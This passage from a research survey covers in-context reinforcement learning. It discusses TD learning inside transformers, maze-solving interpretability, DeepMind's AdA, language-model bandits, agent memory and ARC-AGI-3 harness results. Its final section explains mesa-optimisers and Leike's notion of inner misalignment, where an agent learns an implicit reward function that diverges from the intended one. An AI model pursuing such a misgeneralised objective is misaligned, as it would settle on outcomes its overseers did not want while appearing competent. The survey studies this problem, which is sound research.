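where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. The first layer reads rewards from the slots and leaves TD errors in them, and every later layer uses the current errors to make the next update. The last column has no reward and no next state, so its slot accumulates −w · φ. The network's output is that number with the sign reversed.

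In the example with X and Y, the slots develop as follows when the network has to estimate the value of X.

| After layer | Slot for the move from X | Slot for the move from Y | Implied w | Estimate for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | (0.5, 1.25) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | (0.625, 1.25) | 0.625 |

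Each layer halves the largest remaining error. The network stores its progress in the slots of the remembered transitions, and no position ever contains w itself, so a researcher looking for a stored list of values would not find one.

Unlike the example, the construction by Wang, Blaser and colleagues divides the sum by the number of transitions and allows each layer to multiply it by a matrix, which in the simplest case is a step size. They also construct weights for three relatives of TD, so the same architecture can implement more than one algorithm.

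In this construction, a network with L layers makes L updates each time it processes its context. In a task like the one above, each update carries information back by one step, so if the only reward lies five steps ahead, a three-layer network will estimate the value as zero, however long its context is.

### Whether training finds these weights

Wang, Blaser and colleagues then trained such transformers from random starting weights on random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which the agent moves along a line of states. Each task had its own transition probabilities, rewards and features. The outer loop updated the transformer using the TD errors of its outputs, so it trained only for accurate value estimates. Training could change every entry of the weight matrices. After 4,000 tasks, the matrices of a three-layer transformer closely matched those in the proof, on average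 over 30 training runs, and networks with two and four layers ended up with the same pattern.

Identifying TD required looking at the matrices, because the error would also fall with a longer context if the network simply averaged the rewards that had followed each state. TD did not appear when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task. Similarly, Laskin and colleagues' transformers failed to improve on new tasks after training on only a few.

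The accompanying theory covers less than the experiment. For a single layer, it identifies a family of weight settings with the property that once the weights are in the family, the average training update keeps them there. It doesn't show that training reaches this family, and only some members are known to perform temporal-difference (TD) learning.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) extended the theory to deep networks in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that the TD weights are a global minimum of the training loss as the number of layers grows to infinity. The loss here is the size of the average training update, so when it is zero, training does not change the weights on average. Other weights may also reach zero loss, and training might end at those instead. The proof assumes linear attention, identical weights in every layer, many weights fixed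 in advance, and a context that lists every state with its reward and its expected successor. Such a context fully describes the task, so the network only has to do the calculation.

Their experiment is more informative about how the outer and inner loops relate. They trained 30-layer transformers on 20,000 tasks, once with TD and once with Monte Carlo returns, and the TD weights emerged both times, so the inner algorithm was not a copy of the outer one. This supports what the 2016 bandit experiments had suggested from behaviour alone, although few other algorithms could have emerged in this setting. The prompt presents each state's features, the discounted features of the next state and the reward in separate slots, whereas an agent that works from images or text would have to extract these first.

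### Choosing actions, softmax attention and written steps

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show that a single block of linear attention can also perform the updates of SARSA and actor-critic methods, which improve a policy as well as evaluating it. SARSA estimates the value of each action in each state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so its behaviour improves as its estimates do. Actor-critic methods keep separate parameters for the policy and adjust them to favour actions that had a positive TD error. The block receives a recent trajectory and the current parameters and outputs new parameters. A procedure outside the network uses these to choose actions, collects another trajectory and feeds it back into the block.

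Liang and Lai trained the block to reproduce the exact SARSA or actor-critic update on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions. On 100 new tasks, the frozen block closely tracked the exact algorithm over many rounds of updates. It also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike those in training. But the training target already contained the algorithm, as it does when a transformer imitates learning histories. The proof of convergence applies only if training starts near the solution.

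The actor-critic network also received part of the algorithm in its prompt, a term describing how each policy parameter affects the probability of the action taken. When Liang and Lai replaced this term with the raw features, the network no longer recovered the exact policy update. Their work shows that attention can execute policy improvement, but it gives little reason to think that an agent trained only on reward would learn the same method.

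*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the TD result for softmax attention, which real transformers use. Each layer can correct a state's value by a weighted average of the TD errors in the context, with more weight on states that have similar features. The estimates approach the true values as depth and context length grow, provided that the context visits every state and that each state gives more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to itself, which is over 95 percent when γ is 0.9. In three-layer networks trained on Boyan's chain, the TD pattern became clearer as attention concentrated in this way. The paper shows weights from the point in training where the match was best, so the final network may match less closely.

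A language model can also write intermediate results into its context before it answers, which is known as chain of thought. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer linear transformer that performs one TD update, appends the new w to its context and repeats. The number of updates then depends on how long the network writes and is no longer limited by its depth. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor. This floor depends on how much experience the context contains, because further steps only reprocess the same experience. In the paper's experiments, training over 16 such steps produced weights close to those in the proof. However, this model writes lists of numbers and only evaluates a fixed policy, so a language-model agent that writes sentences about its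 failed attempts may be doing something quite different.

### Finding out what a maze-solving transformer does

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) started from trained networks and tried to discover what they were computing, whereas all the work above starts from a known algorithm and tests whether a network can run or learn it.

They trained a three-layer transformer with Lee and colleagues' supervised method, giving it a record of moves and rewards from a new environment, followed by the current state. A fixed exploratory policy based on a random walk had collected the record, so the network had to learn from experience but not choose how to explore.

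One family of tasks consisted of 5 by 5 grids with a hidden reward. The network received each square as a list of ten random numbers instead of coordinates. Neighbouring squares had related numbers, but every new grid had a new set, so the network had to infer the layout from the recorded moves.

The other family consisted of tree-shaped mazes. The agent can stay put, go back to the parent junction or take one of two branches. The networks trained on irregular trees and were tested on a full tree with seven levels and 127 states, again with new codes.

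When it started at least six steps from the goal on a new grid, the network earned close to the maximum return after a single reward had appeared in its context. Two standard value-learning methods did considerably worse with the same record, as expected, since they had no experience of similar grids. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took a shorter path in over 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for a random policy, and it often crossed squares it had never seen. In the tree mazes, the network performed well after a few rewards.

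Behaviour like this usually counts as a sign of model-based planning, and earlier researchers had interpreted similar agents that way. Fang and Rajan tested this interpretation by examining the network's internals in three ways. They trained linear decoders to read quantities such as position from the activations, estimated how strongly each remembered transition influenced the decision, and blocked the network's access to particular memories at particular layers to see whether its choices got worse.

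The first test was for the values that a model-free learner would use. In the grids, a decoder could read a value for each state, but this value matched the straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves the agent would need. The network seemed to represent geometry, and something resembling a value followed from that. In the trees, the decoded value was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide an agent across the maze.

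Memories near the current state and near the goal influenced the network's decision, while those in between had little or no influence. Blocking access to the intermediate memories did not prevent correct choices. A model-based planner would have to retrieve those intermediate steps. Fang and Rajan concluded that the network used neither standard model-free nor standard model-based reinforcement learning.

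### Two mazes, two strategies

In the grids, the network appears to link neighbouring transitions into a map that gives the remembered squares positions on a plane, then work out the direction from the current square to the goal and move that way. By the second layer, a decoder could recover the position of the current square to within about one square, and the direction of the goal with high accuracy. Blocking memories near the current square or the goal hurt performance when done in the second layer but not in the first or third, which suggests that the network compares the two positions in the second layer.

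This strategy explains the shortcuts. If the goal is three squares to the right and two up, any move to the right or up brings the agent closer, even if it has never travelled the route. The strategy depends on the grids having the same regular layout every time. An agent that follows a compass bearing would presumably get stuck behind a wall that a path planner could go around.

In tree mazes, where a bearing is no use, the network learned a different method. Only six of the 127 states in the test maze require a choice between the two branches, those on the path from the root to the reward. Everywhere else, the right move is back towards the root. The network seems to work backwards from the reward and mark the remembered transitions that lie on this path. To choose an action, it checks whether any marked transition involves its current state. If so, it reads the correct branch from that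 transition, and otherwise it goes back to the parent.

The final layer made the same choices when it could attend only to memories involving the current state, so those memories already contained everything it needed. The marked ones among them were essential. The agent could have been moving towards the reward or away from it, because the network had learned to infer the reverse of a recorded move. It could learn the way from the junction to the reward from a single trip in the opposite direction. An ordinary value learner learns nothing from such a trip, and it performed worse than the network from states that appeared only after the last reward.

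In both mazes, the network adds positions, directions or marks to the remembered transitions as it processes the context, then uses these stored results to make its final decision. The same arrangement appears in the proofs about TD, where TD errors build up in the slots that first held rewards.

The conclusion about planning applies to the moment of decision. The network appears to trace a path backwards from the reward while it processes its memories, before it has to act from any particular state. This is close to what a planner does, so one could reasonably describe the tree strategy as planning in advance. Fang and Rajan also accept that other training conditions might produce more conventional planners. Their two strategies are hypotheses that fit the decoding and blocking results from the best of five trained networks. A decoder can find information that the network doesn't use, though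 the blocking experiments make that less likely for the main steps.

### A language model and a Sokoban player

These networks were small and trained for the purpose. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan et al., 2024) examined Llama 3 70B, which had learned only to predict text but could solve three simple reinforcement-learning tasks from the record in its context. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations down into many components, each active only occasionally, and found some that closely matched TD errors. Intervening on these components changed the model's representations of TD errors and action values, so the signals were part of the computation.

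This is the best evidence that something like TD can arise in networks that weren't built to study it. It does not establish that Llama performs one update per layer, as in the proofs, since a network can compute a TD error in other ways. The tasks were also far simpler than repairing software, and the model may handle longer, messier records differently.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) found evidence of search in a different kind of agent, a type that Guez and colleagues had judged only by its behaviour. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It was trained with a model-free algorithm, and nobody programmed it to plan. Simple decoders could read from its activations where it would move and where it would push the boxes. These plans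 developed over the network's internal steps in a way that resembled a search from both ends, and changing them in the activations changed what the agent did.

The Sokoban agent fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser more closely than any bandit network does. It plans but does not learn in context. The whole puzzle is visible from the start and the rules never change, so the agent has nothing to learn about its task from reward. The networks in the TD proofs do learn in context, but they do not choose actions.

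### What the three views gain

The TD results are the strongest support for the view that in-context reinforcement learning is learned optimisation. A network can contain a recognisable learning algorithm that nobody programmed into it, and the slots explicitly represent an error that successive updates reduce. If gradient descent counts as a search through weights, as it does for Hubinger and colleagues, then repeated TD updates arguably count as a search too. The comparison isn't exact, because TD does not follow the gradient of a fixed score. More importantly, TD makes predictions more accurate without favouring one outcome over another, so by itself it supplies none of the goals that made mesa-optimisers a concern.

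The mazes are the most useful case for the sceptics. In the tree mazes, the network's strategy is largely an elaborate lookup, with a default move when the lookup finds nothing. Its grid strategy resembles Sam Marks's rule of returning to the last rewarded square. However, Marks's agent saw its coordinates, while this network had to reconstruct the map from unfamiliar codes before it could use such a rule. The network is still "only conditioning on observations", but this involves a good deal of computation that the sceptics' simple rules left out.

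The Bayesian view predicts which answer a fully trained network will give, not the steps by which it gets there. The maze networks fit it loosely. They act as if the grid is regular and moves are reversible, and they go back towards the root when the right move is unclear, all of which made sense on their training tasks. However, Fang and Rajan did not compare the network with an exact Bayesian solution, a comparison Mikulik and colleagues did make for bandits. The TD networks fit less well in one respect. Every training task was a version of Boyan's chain, and an ideal Bayesian would use that knowledge to fill gaps in a short record, but the basic TD update doesn't use it. The Bayesian argument assumes that the network can represent the ideal solution, and a network with only a few layers of linear attention may be unable to.

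None of the views predicted the two maze strategies. The same architecture and training method produced a compass for one family of mazes and a set of marked memories for the other, and researchers learned this only by inspecting the trained networks. Researchers did track the TD weights as they formed during training, but they already knew which pattern to look for. All the inspections described here involved small models or narrow tasks. An agent trained on thousands of kinds of task could contain many such strategies, and identifying one would not show which one the agent will use on its next task.

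## How much agents learn beyond the tasks they were trained on

A network can contain a real learning algorithm and still learn too little during use to matter. Sam Marks, who had explained the Dark Room results by a rule about rewarded squares, predicted in the discussion of his post that capabilities from in-context reinforcement learning would be a "rounding error" compared with those from ordinary training. About two years later, he wrote that he still thought so.

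His reason was the limited length of the context. In Dark Room, the context can hold all an agent needs to learn, because one successful episode reveals the goal. In a large environment where outcomes are partly random, the agent has to see the same situation many times to estimate an action's usual effect, and its early observations drop out of the context before it has seen enough.

By a rough calculation, an agent that starts with no knowledge would need about 20,000 steps to learn an environment with 50 situations and four actions in each, where every action either succeeds or fails. It would have 200 probabilities to estimate, and each takes about 100 observations to estimate to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. The Dark Room agents needed at most four episodes of 20 steps. Contexts have grown since then, but in the experiments of Gou and colleagues the record of one task typically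 holds between 60 and 600 turns, which is still far short of 20,000. Marks's argument therefore holds for an agent that has to learn an environment from nothing. It is weaker for an agent that already knows how most environments behave and only has to find out how this one differs.

Gou and colleagues also compared learning in context with changing the weights. On their software tasks, the frozen model with its record solved 76.4 percent, while a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, solved 17.7 percent. On six text-adventure games, the record raised the average score from 18.5 to 45.6, while training with a similar algorithm reached 29.9. The comparison favours learning in context because the record covers the same task the model is about to repeat. Marks's forecast is therefore wrong for agents that repeat a task, but these results do not show how much an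 agent can learn about a task it has never seen.

### An agent trained on billions of tasks

The Dark Room agents trained on one room with a movable goal. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) tests whether much broader training extends what an agent can learn, using DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA).

AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees through first-person images. Each task combines a layout, some objects, a goal, and rules about what happens when objects meet. Under one rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube that come close together are replaced by a purple cube and a new black cube. The designers can hide a whole rule from the agent or only part of it, such as which object it involves. The agent then has to combine objects by trial and error, and a wrong combination can lead to a dead end. The system allows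 more than 10^40 different tasks.

AdA's training follows the 2016 recipe on a much larger scale, and keeps the memory that lasts through all episodes of a task. The agent plays one to six episodes per task, each 10 to 40 seconds long. The version that played alone trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so the researchers tried two ways of choosing tasks automatically. One method compares AdA's score with the score of an agent that does nothing, and keeps the task only if the results suggest AdA can learn from it. The other keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. It estimates regret only in the last episode, so it picks tasks that AdA still handles badly after a chance to adapt. Both methods worked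 much better than random choice, and the regret method did better than the other when the agent had many episodes. With both methods, the training tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method selected for complexity.

Bauer and colleagues then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Its score rose with more episodes on over 80 percent of the tasks. The largest gain came between the first and second episodes, but AdA kept improving up to the thirteenth, more than twice the number of episodes it had played on any task in training. It did as well in the first episode as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

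On one hand-designed task, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found a combination that worked, then carried it out faster in later episodes. After eight episodes, with only a few minutes of experience in memory and no change to its weights, it scored nearly as well on this task as a copy that had received further training on the test tasks.

The researchers also had people play 30 hand-designed tasks. The median scores of people and AdA both rose with practice, and AdA's rose at least as steeply over the first few episodes. This supports the title's claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale, but it does not show that AdA is as capable as a person. People and AdA each solved a few tasks that the other could not. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

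One task that only people solved required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in AdA's training world. Starting AdA's memory with a demonstration usually helped, even though AdA had never trained with demonstrations. However, demonstrations by people could not make up for what the training tasks lacked.

AdA comes closer than the Dark Room agents to passing Marks's test, in which an agent has to learn a different kind of task in context. Its new tasks had different goals and rules, and many of them required experimentation. But every task used the same physics, the same language for goals and the same kinds of object. The variety of training tasks also mattered. AdA did worse on new tasks when its training pool had 200 million tasks than when it had 25 billion, and the smaller pool hurt the larger of two models more.

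The results partly support Marks on memory. AdA's scores rose as the researchers lengthened its memory, even when the shorter memory already held all its experience. But agents trained on at most six episodes stopped improving after 13, and giving them more memory did not help. When the researchers trained AdA on up to 24 episodes and extended its memory to match, it kept learning for more than half an hour. Agents apparently have to learn how to use a longer memory before it helps them keep improving over many episodes.

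### Early language models and the bandit

Nobody had trained the first large language models to explore. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could do it anyway by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem in words. In the main version, the best of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. At every step, the model received a description of the problem and the history of its pulls, then chose an arm.

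With a plain prompt, GPT-4 failed in more than 60 percent of runs because after some early point it never chose the best arm again. The same can happen to a *greedy* agent, which tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the highest average reward so far. The best arm gives no reward on its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first pull with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. If both happen, the best arm's average is zero and another arm's average always stays above zero, so the agent never returns to the best arm. This alone happens in about 35 percent of runs. Agents using other models and prompts failed by pulling all arms about equally often and never settling on one.

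Only one combination of model and prompt that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried explored well. It gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a table of each arm's pull count and average reward. Its rewards were comparable to those of Thompson sampling. Without the table, the same setup failed. The table is a sufficient statistic, like the counter in the two-armed bandit, so an outside program had done the part of the learning that GPT-4 could not do reliably. The team concluded that models might need special training to explore in complex environments, where nobody knows how to write such a summary.

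*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) found a different weakness. The models sorted short texts into categories, such as customer questions to a bank into 77 types, and were told after each answer only whether it was right. They hardly learned when the context held every past question, answer and verdict, but learned well when the researchers left out the wrong answers. In the most stable version, each past success also had only a one-in-ten chance of being included, so the context changed from question to question and the model's answers varied more. With this version, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank questions rose from 6.2 to 72.2 percent.

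The researchers measured accuracy on questions outside the model's record, so the improvement goes beyond repeating earlier answers. Removing or reversing the verdicts left almost no gain, which shows that the improvement also depended on reward. Models still learned when the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless labels, but less well unless the researchers also supplied one correct example of each category. Meaningful names let a model start from what it already knows, but that knowledge can also mislead it. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) attributes biases in how models explore to such prior associations.

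A wrong answer is much less informative here than in the two-armed bandit. If all 77 categories are equally likely, a right answer gives log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits of information, while a wrong answer rules out one category and gives about 0.02 bits. An ideal learner would still gain a little from failures, but these models did worse when they saw them. The rule "keep only successes" was a part of the learning method that ran in the researchers' program, outside the network.

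### A number after every attempt

The models in both studies are now old. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones on harder tasks, with an even simpler method. The model answers and receives a number labelled "Reward". The program then adds the answer and its reward to the context, whether the answer succeeded or failed, and prompts the model again. In one version, the instructions alternate between asking for an answer different from all earlier ones and asking for the best answer based on the earlier answers and their rewards. In another, the model decides whether to explore.

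In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and supplied the reward, rating after each step how likely it was that the remaining numbers could still make 24. After 50 attempts, the method with alternating instructions had solved 90 percent of 100 problems, compared with 49 percent for 50 independent attempts. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, reached 47 percent, and Reflexion, in which it writes down lessons from each attempt, reached 44 percent. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt solved it, so they overstate how well the model did on its last attempt.

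More attempts alone can't explain the difference, because there were just as many independent attempts. To test whether the model gained simply from seeing its old answers and avoiding them, Song and colleagues ran a version that asked for a new answer each time but showed no rewards. Its best results were clearly worse. Performance also fell when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context. The explicit instruction to explore was not essential, because a version that always asked for the best answer did about as well as the full method.

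In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 could have worked out everything in the reward by itself. The method may help it apply knowledge it already had, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation with 30 science tasks, the rewards for reaching intermediate goals come from outside the model. The method outperformed the alternatives there by about 20 percent.

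The clearest evidence of learning comes from a more artificial test, in which the model wrote abstracts for scientific papers published after its training data ended. Only the reward gave it information about the real text. Independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the model with rewards in its context kept getting closer to the real abstracts over 200 rounds. Its weights could not have contained this information, so the model must have extracted it from the rewards.

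In Qwen3-32B, about 29 percent of the attention heads examined attended more to either high-reward or low-reward answers than chance would explain. This shows that the network processes good and bad answers differently, though a good answer may also attract attention for reasons other than its reward.

Olympiad mathematics gives a more mixed picture. The figures are percentages of problems solved in two competitions, AIME and HMMT.

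| Model | Test | No repeated attempts | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Rewards in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
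| Phi-4 | AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-4 | HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The table shows several ties and one loss for Song and colleagues' method, although they write that it consistently beats the alternatives. The method has no clear advantage when Qwen3-32B reasons at length before answering. A model that can test and discard ideas within one answer may have less to gain from a record of earlier answers. That would fit the view of Marks, who accepted that extra computation during use might matter a great deal but did not expect in-context reinforcement learning to be an efficient way to apply it.

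### Teaching an agent to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning could provide the training that Krishnamurthy and colleagues thought a language-model agent might need. As in *RL²*, the agent would be trained to maximize its total reward over several episodes of each task, which can make early exploration worthwhile.

For example, suppose that a software agent has three attempts at a task, each worth 1 if it succeeds. A familiar repair works half of the time on every attempt. An unfamiliar repair either always works on this task or never does, and the chance that it always works is 0.4. If training treats each attempt as a separate task with no record, the agent should use the familiar repair, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Over three attempts that strategy earns an expected 1.5. An agent that tries the unfamiliar repair first, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, expects

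0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.8.

That is more than 1.5, so exploring first is better. AdA's results are consistent with this. Training AdA on more episodes per task improved its later performance, even when its memory stayed the same length. Bauer and colleagues took this as a sign that it had learned better ways to explore.

Another option is to leave the language model as it is and add a small learner that explores by design. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, do this for agents that choose among software tools. Just before each choice, they read out the frozen model's internal state as a list of numbers u. For every tool a, the added layer keeps its own weights θ and a table A that records the situations in which the agent has used the tool. It chooses the tool with the highest score,

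θ · u + α √(uᵀ A⁻¹ u).

The first term predicts the reward, and the second is a bonus like UCB1's, except that it depends on how often the agent has used the tool in similar situations. If u is always the single number 1, A starts at 1 and grows by 1 with each use, so the bonus is α at first and α/2 after three uses. Feedback changes only the added layer. On four tool-use benchmarks, the agent improved as it worked through a stream of tasks and eventually outperformed both a fixed agent and one that adapted through its prompt.

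This is test-time adaptation, but most of the learning happens outside the context, in numbers that the added layer updates during use. It also requires much better feedback than most agents receive. In the experiments, the agent found out after every step whether the tool it had just chosen belonged to the correct solution.

### What an agent gains from its own notes

Agents in commercial use usually get much less feedback, often only whether a case ended well. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much an agent can learn from such feedback if it keeps notes. Their company makes the memory system they tested.

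The experiments used simulated customer conversations at a bank. The agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database. A program checks the final state of the database. The baseline agent can search all the documents but remembers nothing from earlier conversations, so any gain from memory is in addition to what the documents provide.

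After each conversation, the agent with memory writes a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, it learns only whether it succeeded. If it failed, it is allowed to record what to avoid but not to guess the right action. In the other condition, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In later conversations, the agent has to decide when to search its notes.

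In each condition, the agent attempted 97 tasks four times each. With Mistral Large, the one-bit verdict raised the average success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved in four attempts. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. To save money, the researchers did not test the verdict alone on that model.

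The averages include the first attempt at each task, when the memory agents did about as well as the baseline. The rate over the other three attempts must therefore have been about 1.8 times the baseline with verdicts and 3.1 times with corrections. But because the agents repeated the same tasks, the correction after the first attempt was the answer to the second, so the 3.1 figure measures how well an agent can store, find and apply an answer. The 1.8 figure is better evidence of learning, because a verdict does not contain the solution.

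The first attempts suggest that lessons from one task helped little with another. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any. If the tasks ran one after another, the memory held dozens of lessons by the end of this first round, yet the success rate was still close to the baseline.

In another test, each model read the notes that the other had written from corrections. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points over its baseline, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 6.6. What the agents had learned was therefore in the notes and could be used by a different model, although the notes again came from the same set of tasks.

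*Memento-Skills* (2026) offers better evidence of learning that carries over to other tasks. Its agent keeps a library of *skills*, which are folders of written instructions and code, and picks one to carry out for each task. After a failure, the system looks for the skill most responsible and rewrites it, or replaces it if it keeps failing. Before accepting a change, the system can test the new version on an example it made up.

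The language model's weights stay fixed, but a separately trained model chooses the skills. Test accuracy was higher than in a version whose skills did not change, by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. The reported relative gains imply rises from about 52 to 66 percent and from about 18 to 39 percent. Skills transferred best when the library covered the same subject areas as the test. AdA has similar limits, but here the agent builds up its coverage during use.

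### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is hard to solve without adapting. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 environments without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch.

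An agent scores (h / a)² on each level, up to a maximum of 1, where a is the number of actions it takes to complete the level and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as that player scores 1 percent for the level, so trying everything is not a useful strategy. Reasoning does not lower the score, because only actions in the game count.

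Scores rose quickly over the following months. The *harness* in the table is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model can retain between moves.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | Standard | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
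| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider's own | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider's own | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider's harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra's weights were the same with both harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that when both harnesses led to a solution, runs with the provider's harness used 49 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were more than three times as fast.

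An agent's performance can depend strongly on what it retains of its own experience. Astra did much better with its history intact and reasoning effort set to none than with only its notes and maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Sol completed all six levels of one game when it kept its reasoning and a compressed history, although no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

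Because of the squared formula, an agent that solved every level with 26 percent more actions than the human standard would also score about 62.7 percent. The gap therefore does not mean that Astra failed more than a third of the levels with the standard harness. Part of the gap may come from the model wasting moves to work out again what it had already understood.

The gap also doesn't show that the provider's harness solved the games for the model. A harness can do that if its makers build it around a particular game. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1 percent in a familiar environment and 0 percent in an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that are open to every customer. Retained reasoning and compression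 are general settings, but because Astra used them, it is still misleading to compare its 99.9 percent with another model's score on the standard harness.

A high score also doesn't show how much a model learned after the game began, because an agent that recognises a game at once is mostly identifying a task it already knows. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. The model improved far less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The maker of these games thought the pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles, although the results cannot show what data Anthropic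 used.

Astra's record in the games themselves looks more like learning. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, with its own shorthand for keeping track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In a statement included in OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praised how efficiently the model learned to solve new environments. This learning relies more on what the model observes than on reward, so it is test-time adaptation in the broad sense but only partly in-context reinforcement learning.

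*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent in December using a provider's harness. The team that won the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 percent with a system that anyone can run offline.

On the standard harness, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score by 55 points. Changing the harness while keeping Astra's weights fixed added another 37. By that measure training contributed more, as Marks expected, but the contribution from retained experience was far from negligible. The two are also hard to separate in games without instructions, where one of the main things a model can gain from better training is the ability to work out the rules once it starts to play.

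## What an agent pursues when it learns during use

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 have no stated goal, so an agent has to work out what counts as success before it can get better at achieving it. Many deployed agents face a similar problem. A software agent sees error messages and test results but rarely finds out whether the person who asked for a change is happy with it. If nobody tells an agent how well it is doing, it can only improve by its own standard, which comes mainly from its training.

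### A reward function that the agent carries with it

In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike adapts the *RL²* design to describe this situation. The agent still plays several episodes of each new task and keeps its memory between them, but it sees only observations, not rewards. After each task, the trainers add up the rewards it earned and use the total to adjust its weights. Once the agent is in use, nobody calculates rewards.

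The agent can still adapt if something in its observations correlates with reward. It has to learn these correlations during training so that it can later judge which of its attempts went well. Leike concludes that such an agent will do well only if it learns a representation of the reward function. This representation is usually implicit in the network and hard to read. He defines the agent as inner-misaligned if its implicit reward function does not match the desired one on the tasks it encounters in use.

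Leike presents this as a problem with learned optimisers, but his definition doesn't require an internal search. It also applies to an agent that follows a counter, if observations change the counter.

His toy example is a bandit whose arms return no reward. Each pull produces a list of numbers o, and the trainers calculate the reward as r = f(o), with the same f for every task. To find the better arm, the agent needs its own approximation of f. In use, the arms work in the same way but produce observations from a different distribution. A network that approximates f well on familiar observations may approximate it badly on these, in which case the agent explores competently but settles on the wrong arm.

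### The yellow star and the red gem

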